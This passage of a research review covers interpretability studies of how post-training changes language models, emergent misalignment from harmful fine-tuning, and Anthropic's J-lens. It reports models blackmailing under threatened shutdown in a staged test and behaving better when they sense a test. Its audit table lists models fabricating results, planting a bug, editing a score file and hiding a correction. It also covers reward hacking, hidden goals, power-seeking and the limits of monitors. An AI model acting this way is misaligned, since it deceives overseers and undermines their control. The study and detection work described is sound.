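Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives about 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives about −1. If the margins of both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, d′ is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. For example, if the averages are 5.5 and 3.7 and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 1.8.

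Probes two thirds of the way up the network separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. A classifier that only counted words did as well or better, so the useful information was ordinary vocabulary and style. The models made little use of it in their own answers. The table gives the d′ of those answers before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt.

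| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

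Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The mean change over the six model families was −0.34 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), but two families barely changed. Laubrock repeated the test with two other wordings of the prompt, and sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The mean change over all three wordings was similar, at −0.29.

Many of the values are negative, which means the margins ranked the texts in reverse. For post-trained Qwen3 on the newspaper segments, a d′ of −1.01 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24, so the AI text had the higher margin for "AI" in about a quarter of the possible pairs.

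The misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found can't make the evidence for "AI" stronger for human texts than for AI texts. Moving a threshold amounts to adding the same constant to every margin, which leaves their order, and so AUC and d′, unchanged. These models often had both a misplaced threshold and a reversed ranking. In 23 of 36 conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, so a negative d′ here describes the ranking behind the answers and doesn't mean that most answers were wrong.

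Laubrock also told the models how common AI texts were. For an ideal judge, raising the stated share from 20 to 80 per cent should add the same amount to every margin:

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models' margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average. In five of the six post-trained models, margins rose by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-trained models produce more extreme margins in general. Sensitivity changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

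The inverse ranking probably comes from cues that were misleading for these texts. On the chat messages, the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the human messages contained more long words and adjectives. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and elaborate, but he can't test this with the data. The cues also differ between genres. When he applied a probe trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, it too ranked them backwards in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. A negative d′ could therefore come from one fixed rule that works for some kinds of text and fails for others.

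Sixteen correctly labelled texts in the prompt reliably raised sensitivity on the chat messages in 8 of 11 model conditions. But the post-trained model remained less sensitive than its base model in all five comparisons, so a mistaken idea of AI writing that examples can correct explains at most part of the difference.

### Where the change sits

The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, the fall in both models occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then located the fall within the models using model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and passes the activations between them unchanged. This works because the checkpoints share an architecture and descend from the same weights.

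In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the lower layers determined the result, so training must have altered more than the last steps of the computation. Combining the first 8 layers of the base model with the upper 24 layers of the fine-tuned model gave a d′ of 0.59, slightly better than the intact base model's 0.43. The reverse combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first 6 fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full deficit.

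The early weights contain the difference, but this doesn't show that the network computes it there. The combination had a d′ of −0.50, much worse than the intact fine-tuned Apertus at −0.04, so combining the layers introduced new errors. On the chat messages, early fine-tuned layers alone did not reproduce the effect in either model.

Laubrock used activation patching to locate the change within the prompt. The text came before the question, so information about the text could reach the answer only through later positions. When he swapped the layer 16 activations of the base and fine-tuned checkpoints at the words of the text, sensitivity hardly changed. When he swapped them at the positions after the text, the whole difference in sensitivity moved with them. Fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41, and its base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

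Results at the lower layers varied more between models. Giving the Apertus base model the fine-tuned model's activations for the text at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22 to 46 per cent of the difference. In OLMo 2, the same exchange transferred none of it at any layer.

Probe results also suggest that post-training changed the representation of the text little. A probe trained on one version of a model and tested on the other lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at the text positions. In the upper layers of the final position, where the answer forms, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9. Probing only the text positions would therefore barely reveal the effect of post-training. The comparison is most informative for the chat messages, because the probes often reached their maximum score on the other texts, which would have hidden small changes.

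### Answers that post-training repaired

Post-training can also bring answers closer to what a probe recovers. Laubrock used 748 public pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," with one true and one false statement in each pair. Probes separated true from false perfectly in all six base models, for a d′ of 4.54, the maximum measurable. The answers of the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models scored only 0.80 and −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54, respectively. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered perfectly. Post-training did not change Qwen3's answers but lowered OLMo 3's d′ to 3.80.

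Another probe suggests what had gone wrong. Laubrock trained it on simple affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and tested it on negated ones. In both faulty base models, it ranked the negated statements backwards. The direction it had learned apparently encoded whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, though only weakly in OLMo 2. He did not test whether the base models' individual answers followed this direction.

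This time the change involved the middle layers, and in OLMo 2 it affected how the model represents the statement. Inserting the fine-tuned activations for the statement's words into layer 12 of the base model transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. It still transferred 75 per cent when the question came after the statement, so the fine-tuned model must have encoded negation differently before it reached the question. In Apertus, the statement's activations transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement appeared at the positions after the statement. The probe at the final position scored perfectly before and after training in both models, so it did not reveal this difference.

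The results for negation and authorship weaken a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Post-training mostly changed how the models used information they already had. But the changes extended to early and middle layers, sometimes altering how the models represented the text, and they made some judgments much better and others worse.

### Two thousand labelled examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two judgments moved in opposite directions. A search of OLMo 2's data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and a pattern search can miss unusual phrasings, so Laubrock ran an experiment.

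He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model several times on the same 20,000 conversations. Most runs also included 1,994 judgments of German news texts, with only the question or labels differing between runs. The table gives the d′ of the resulting answers.

| Added judgments | New texts of the training kind | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
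| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Authorship, more formal texts labelled AI | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| An unrelated question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels made the model's answers much better on news and textbooks, including texts from a generator that the training had not covered, but it pushed the answers on chat messages below chance. The probe results barely changed. On the chat messages, a probe still reached 1.32 on the fine-tuned model, compared with 1.42 on the base model.

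Laubrock tested what the answers depended on by training a probe to recognise AI news in the original base model and applying it to the chat messages, which it ranked backwards. The margins of the models trained with correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with this probe's scores, compared with 0.04 for the models trained with random labels. Similar wording explains little of this, because the correlation was still 0.63 after he controlled for a word-counting classifier. Training had apparently connected the answer to a signal for AI news that the base model already contained, and this signal is reversed for chat messages.

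The experiment shows that a few labels can set the direction in which a model uses its internal information, but it does not explain the original decline. The official fine-tuning of OLMo 2 used about 940,000 conversations and lowered d′ to about −0.5 on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, whereas the 20,000 conversations alone left d′ close to its starting value.

### Harmful advice and the effect of reasoning

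Training can also change a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how this effect grows with the share of bad examples. It does not rely on the models' descriptions of their own habits, because the altered weights produce those descriptions too.

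Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each training set had 6,000 medical questions with answers, and only the share of subtly harmful answers varied. He then asked the models 30 new questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would accept more resources, access or autonomy than their task required. Another language model classified the replies, and only a clear refusal of the extra resources counted as aligned. The baseline was a model fine-tuned on correct advice alone.

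The internal reading came from code published by Nghiem and colleagues. For a trait such as power-seeking, their method finds a direction that separates responses with the trait from responses without it. Kaplan measured how far Qwen's activations at layer 16 had moved along that direction, averaged the result over 115 prompts, and expressed it as a percentage of the movement caused by entirely harmful training data.

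| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking reading | Fall in aligned replies, reasoning off | Fall in aligned replies, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

With reasoning on, no fall was distinguishable from zero at doses below 90 per cent, although the internal reading began to move at the 25 per cent dose. Harmful medical advice followed the same pattern. At the 75 per cent dose, Qwen gave harmful answers to 42 per cent of new medical questions with reasoning off and to 2 per cent with it on.

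The early internal shift is less certain than the later one. Two training runs on identical data, with different random seeds, differed by 16 percentage points on the power-seeking reading, nearly as much as the 20 per cent at the lowest dose in the table. On Llama, at the 75 per cent dose, the internal reading had reached 94 per cent of its final value, but aligned replies had fallen by only 18.6 of an eventual 30.6 points, or about 61 per cent. Kaplan describes both measures as near their full shift at that dose, which fits the internal reading better than the replies.

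Kaplan also took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, before the model had written anything. They match the answers Qwen gives in that setting. The disagreement is therefore between how the model tends to answer directly and how the same weights behave after reasoning. The readings cannot predict that later behaviour because part of the computation that produces it has not happened yet.

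A little reasoning greatly reduced the loss of aligned replies. In a separate run at the 75 per cent dose, aligned replies fell by 20.9 points without reasoning and by 4.7 points when the model could reason for up to 256 tokens, often without finishing. In another run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. Aligned replies fell by about 15 points with either filler, compared with 22.9 points with nothing and 4.7 with real reasoning. The content of the reasoning evidently matters, and having a reasoning phase at all may matter too, though the evidence that filler helps is weak.

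One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning allows earlier safety training to take effect again. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would help decide between them, but Kaplan has not tried this. Reasoning also made the baseline model more aligned, which leaves less room for differences to appear, but that could not account for a 30-point fall. An exploratory check found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of replies, so there was little sign that the model planned one thing and said another.

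A serious weakness of the internal readings is that fine-tuning on correct advice can also move them. In Qwen, correct advice alone caused a shift in the power-seeking reading about twice as large as the additional shift from the harmful content, yet the model's replies did not become more self-interested. An auditor who compared the harmful version with the original model would see a large shift, about two thirds of it unrelated to the harmful advice. Kaplan therefore compares each model with one fine-tuned on the same questions with correct answers. That model is a suitable baseline, although it is not quite harmless. With reasoning off, the correct-advice version of Qwen refused 31 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original.

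### A persona feature that appeared before the behaviour

Finding trait directions requires choosing the traits in advance. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead searched 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features for changes caused by fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in several fields and compared its average feature activations before and after. They then steered the model with each of 1,000 features that showed large increases, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour.

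The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. This is causal evidence, which the trait readings on Qwen lack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many personas from its original training text, and that training on incorrect answers strengthens the personas likely to give them, which makes those personas' other behaviors more likely too.

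They then varied the share of incorrect answers in a set of 6,000 training examples. When 5 per cent were incorrect, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, but the misalignment score on 44 test prompts was still 0 per cent. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health examples or 75 per cent of the code examples were incorrect.

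A score of zero on 44 prompts doesn't rule out rare or different misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in how its coding tasks were graded. It also scored 0 per cent on the 44 prompts while the feature was more active, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in broader tests. The early rise is unlikely to be a general effect of fine-tuning, because the change in this feature perfectly separated the models trained on correct data from the misaligned ones.

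The feature was easier to find than it would be in a real audit, because Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had models that showed it clearly. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. Most candidates are irrelevant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that the majority of the features that changed most concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. However, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay increased in all the models, while those for refusal decreased.

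Internal readings do not always give an early warning. According to Kaplan, the monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues detects significant drift at about the point in training when responses become measurably misaligned. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), activation along an "evil" direction tracked how strongly the answers expressed that trait. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes recording internal measures and responses together throughout fine-tuning, alongside matched benign runs. This would show whether the internal measures or the responses change first.

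## Why only some internal states can be put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that starts from the model's vocabulary rather than from a trait chosen in advance. For each word, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, argues that a model can report only a small part of its internal state, that it uses this same part for flexible reasoning, and that most of its processing happens elsewhere. If so, a probe and a self-report can disagree simply because the model uses the information in a form it cannot report.

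### From a small change to a list of words

The method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Take the activation h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t, and change it by a small amount δ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and, through attention, at later positions t′. If δ is small enough, the effect is nearly proportional to it:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

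The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number of the final activation changes per unit change in the j-th number of the earlier activation.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on what that prompt asks. In a question about the number of legs an animal has, an activation for "spider" might mainly make "8" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, over all starting positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

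J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

E stands for the average. The averaging is meant to keep the effects that an activation has across many contexts, such as making the word "spider" more likely, and to remove those that depend on one question. The researchers compute J(ℓ) once for each layer and can then apply it to any activation h(ℓ) from that layer:

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

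J(ℓ) converts the activation into the form it would typically take at the end of the network. The function norm rescales the result, as the model does before its own output step. The unembedding matrix W then gives every token a score, and the reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

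The logit lens leaves out J(ℓ), so it can miss a concept that an earlier layer represents differently from later layers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, layer 20 represents "orange" as (1, 0), and the row of W for "orange" is (0, 1). The logit lens multiplies that row by the activation, which gives "orange" a score of 0. If later layers usually move the first number into the second place, J(20) does the same, and the J-lens gives a score of 1.

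For a prompt with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the J-lens listed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but listed fragments such as "vah" in earlier ones. The tuned lens listed "red" from early on because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens recovered that step best, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

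The lens needs little data. It beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 text samples, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found in Qwen3-VL-8B that the similarities between layers looked much the same with 100 samples as with 1,000. Its readings may reflect less of the upcoming text than its definition suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, conclude from a mathematical analysis that the readings break down into predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text.

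### A calculation done while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. They applied the lens at the token "ook" in "crookedly". In earlier layers it listed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers the reading switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. The model output only the sentence about the painting, so a reader could not tell that it had done any arithmetic.

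Over many trials with calculations and with categories such as citrus fruits, the target word often topped the reading when the model was told to think about it, and almost never did when the model was given no instruction. When the model was told to ignore the concept, the rate was in between. Naming a concept is apparently enough to activate it to some degree, so its presence in a reading does not mean that the model is following an instruction to think about it.

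Nor does finding "nine" in a reading show that the model used it to reach "seven". To test whether such words matter, the researchers exchange one concept for another inside the activation. Each token has its own J-lens vector v, the corresponding row of W J(ℓ). For "spider" and "ant", an activation can be written as

h = a v(spider) + b v(ant) + r

where r is the part at right angles to both vectors. The exchange swaps the two amounts and leaves r alone:

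h′ = b v(spider) + a v(ant) + r

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the exchange changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, it produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The vector for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping the animals would only replace one answer with another. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model was probably using the animal to compute the answer.

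### Which part of a concept the model can report

The J-lens is built from effects on output words, so changing its vectors should alter what a model says. The stronger claim is that other activity representing the same concept has much less effect on what the model says. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts.

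They then approximated each concept vector with a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, using no negative weights. This sum is the concept's J-space part. The number of vectors has to be limited because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, and with enough J-lens vectors one could build almost any activation. The J-space contains only the activations that one can build from a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of a concept vector's variance, and the remainder held about 93 per cent.

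In the main test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another, using either the J-space parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. They ran a similar test on 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, where the new answer had to be the model's most likely one. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance in that test.

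| What the researchers exchanged | Naming a chosen item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | No effect | 6% |

In the naming test, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, which favours the J-space part. That part has 6.5 per cent of the variance, so its length is only √0.065, or about a quarter, of the whole vector's, and the remainder is normally almost four times as long as the J-space part. But size can't explain the difference, because the remainder led to few correct reports even at several times the strength in a related test, where the researchers injected a concept and asked the model what it noticed. The last row of the table also suggests that the remainder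 works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The J-lens doesn't capture everything a model can use. In another test, the researchers applied the same exchange to questions about a country, month, animal or number. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't say whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

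### Using information without being able to report it

A model can use the same piece of information through the J-space in one task and without it in another. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages, even though the language's name appeared in the readings about equally often in all the tasks.

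Other information enters the J-space only when a task needs it there. To continue a text with lines of equal width, a model must track how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, number words were almost entirely absent from the J-lens reading, and replacing number words in the forties with ones in the sixties in the J-space did not affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared in the reading and the model answered "46". Making the same replacement then changed its answer to "65".

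A self-report can be wrong or missing even when the model has the right information and is using it for something else. The lens would find a line's length only when the model had to report it or calculate with it, while a probe trained on line length might also find it when the model was using it for something else.

One explanation is that reports and unfamiliar combinations of steps need a format that many parts of the network can use, whereas a well-practised task can rely on its own pathway. The weights provide some evidence for this. In the middle layers, the next multilayer perceptron amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it did not amplify the output directions of single neurons in this way. These broad connections could explain why information in the J-space is available for many tasks, but Gurnee and colleagues do not know what causes particular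 information to enter it.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

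The J-space also has limited capacity. Its contents account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readings at any point, across all the middle layers combined. When the words were related, such as names of animals, the readings contained nearly the whole category after a few items, including animals that had not yet appeared in the list. In this case, the model seems to hold the category rather than a record of each word.

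### Unspoken assessments in alignment tests

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone. An AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it wrote anything, the readings included "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival". They also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had recognised the scenario as staged.

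The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs, or 7 per cent. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, although the model still declined to blackmail in most runs and often gave ethical reasons. Some of the removed directions, such as "fake", may also help the model to doubt false claims in general, so part of the rise could have occurred because the model became less sceptical overall.

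The model did not put the recognition into words at first, but in most unmodified runs it later did so in its reasoning. Here the lens revealed early what an observer with access to the reasoning would usually have learned anyway. The lens had a greater advantage in cases from Anthropic's audits where the problem did not appear in the model's text.

| Model and situation | What the model did | Words in the reading |
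|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 receives fabricated search results about Anthropic | Left them out and reported invented research progress | fake, injection, fraud |
| Opus 4.6 fails to find a bug in a program | Decided to insert one and present it as a discovery | panic, fake |
| Opus 4.6 has to improve a performance score | Edited the file containing the score | manipulation, realistic |
| Opus 4.6 receives a wrong result from a tool | Substituted the right value without saying so | hiding, secret |

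These words need careful interpretation because a list does not show how its concepts relate. Only the context shows that "fake" refers to the search results in the first case and to the model's own action in the second. In the last case, "hiding" appeared before the wrong result had arrived. The researchers attribute it to the instructions, which described tool calls as private, and not to any plan to deceive.

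Another experiment produced a clearer conflict between reading and output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, where no choice was obviously correct. They later made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared in the reading far more strongly than when they made it begin with its preferred option or a factual error. After beginning with the rejected option, the model still argued for it in 88 per cent of cases, whereas after beginning with a factual error, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

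The word "BUT" was much weaker in the base model on the same text, so post-training probably produced this reaction. Post-training also changed when reactions appear. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While still reading the message, the post-trained model had "unsafe" and "WARNING" in its J-space, whereas the base model had words such as "pain" and "feels".

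The lens could also pick out models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks. When it began its response to an ordinary coding request with "I", the lens prominently showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". It showed almost none for a normal model. These words already appeared after the model was trained on documents describing the exploits, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They may partly reflect what the model had read, as well as what it was disposed to do.

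Another model had a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the reward models used to train it. "Reward" or "bias" appeared in its readings even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, but never in the comparison model's readings. The logit lens showed neither word. As with the toxic persona feature, the researchers already knew what to look for.

With emotion words such as "panic", it can also be unclear whose emotion is being described. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5. According to Gurnee and colleagues' summary of that work, the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or the assistant. A reading of fear alone therefore doesn't show that the assistant is in a fear-like state.

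### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say should change how it acts, even when it doesn't say those things. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers had the model work on 10,000 tasks, stopped it at a random point in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get suitable answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then deleted the principles from the examples and trained the model to produce the answers without them. This training used only the text of the answers and never rewarded better behaviour in the tasks.

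Nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect during the tests. In one test, it was given 27 long transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, and was asked for a progress report. In another, it was given 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, such as overstating a client's legal risk to earn more fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 (full disclosure) to 1 (open deception).

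| Test | Model | Score | Score after removing ethics-related directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | After training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | Before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role | After training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the readings, even before the model began its answer. The right-hand column gives the scores after the researchers removed the J-lens directions for such words. On the fabricated bug, nearly all the improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that it depended on these directions.

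The second test supports this less well. Removing the directions made the untrained model more deceptive too, so the fair comparison is between the two models with the directions removed, which scored 0.48 untrained and 0.23 trained. That difference of 0.25 is about three quarters of the original 0.33, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it came from other contents of the J-space or from changes that the lens does not capture.

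### What the lens can miss

Each J-lens vector stands for one token, but many concepts need several. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear in a recognisable form. The researchers could not interpret some readings. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and it is unclear whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens fails there.

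For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass the J-space, much as the line-length count does, so a clean reading may not mean the behaviour is absent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used the lens on a model conditioned to accept facts stated in its prompt. When the prompt contained a false fact, words related to falsity appeared well above their normal rate in the original model's readings, but not in the conditioned model's. This is consistent with the conditioned model treating the fact as true, but it could also be representing the falsehood in a form that the lens can't read.

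Other groups have begun to repeat parts of the work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic commissioned. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, tried the web-spinning animal example on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The J-lens listed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

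A larger comparison suggests that the J-lens has a smaller advantage. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both lenses on Minerva-7B to find prompts on which the model suppressed a target word. In the later middle layers, the J-lens found 25 such prompts and the logit lens found 21. All four disagreements favoured the J-lens, and the paper treats this as clear superiority. But if the two lenses were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same lens one time in eight. In the early layers, the disagreements went both ways, as expected from noise.

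These comparisons on Gemma and Minerva test what the lens can read, not whether the J-space has a special causal role. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used the lens on agents built from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and reports that agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise internally. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a successor to the lens, the J++-lens, which keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

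### Access without a claim about experience

The term "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel and outside awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where other processes can use it for speech, reasoning and planning. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness and distinguish it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something similar to access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likewise says that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

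In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, distinguish global availability from self-monitoring. Global availability is the ability to use selected information flexibly, and self-monitoring is the ability to represent one's own knowledge and errors. They find clear evidence of global availability in the J-space and preliminary signs of self-monitoring. Their commentary is not fully independent, since it grew out of an exchange with one of the original paper's authors that led to new experiments, and they used Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft.

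One of Dehaene and Naccache's objections concerned ignition, the sudden change in brain activity when a stimulus becomes conscious. Gurnee and colleagues later tested for something similar by blending the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the network's depth, it settled close to the activation for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of limited capacity, but are not sure that the limits resemble human ones.

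Dehaene and Naccache also point to larger differences between Claude and the human brain. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, though it can feed its own output back in as text. Claude has no body that produces pleasure or pain, and a conversation leaves no lasting memory in its weights. They doubt that Claude has any sense of a continuous self.

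The disagreement about phenomenal consciousness is mainly philosophical, and no measurement of the J-space could settle it. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of subjective experience to disappear once science explains how conscious information is processed. People who accept this will see the J-space as evidence of some degree of consciousness, but those who think experience requires more than the right functions, such as a biological substrate, will not.

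The model's own descriptions of experience don't settle whether it has any, either. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 described its stream of consciousness, the text remained fluent but became mechanical and detached. The same happened when the model described how a person feels while waiting for news they dread. The J-space evidently helps the model write about experience, whether its own or someone else's.

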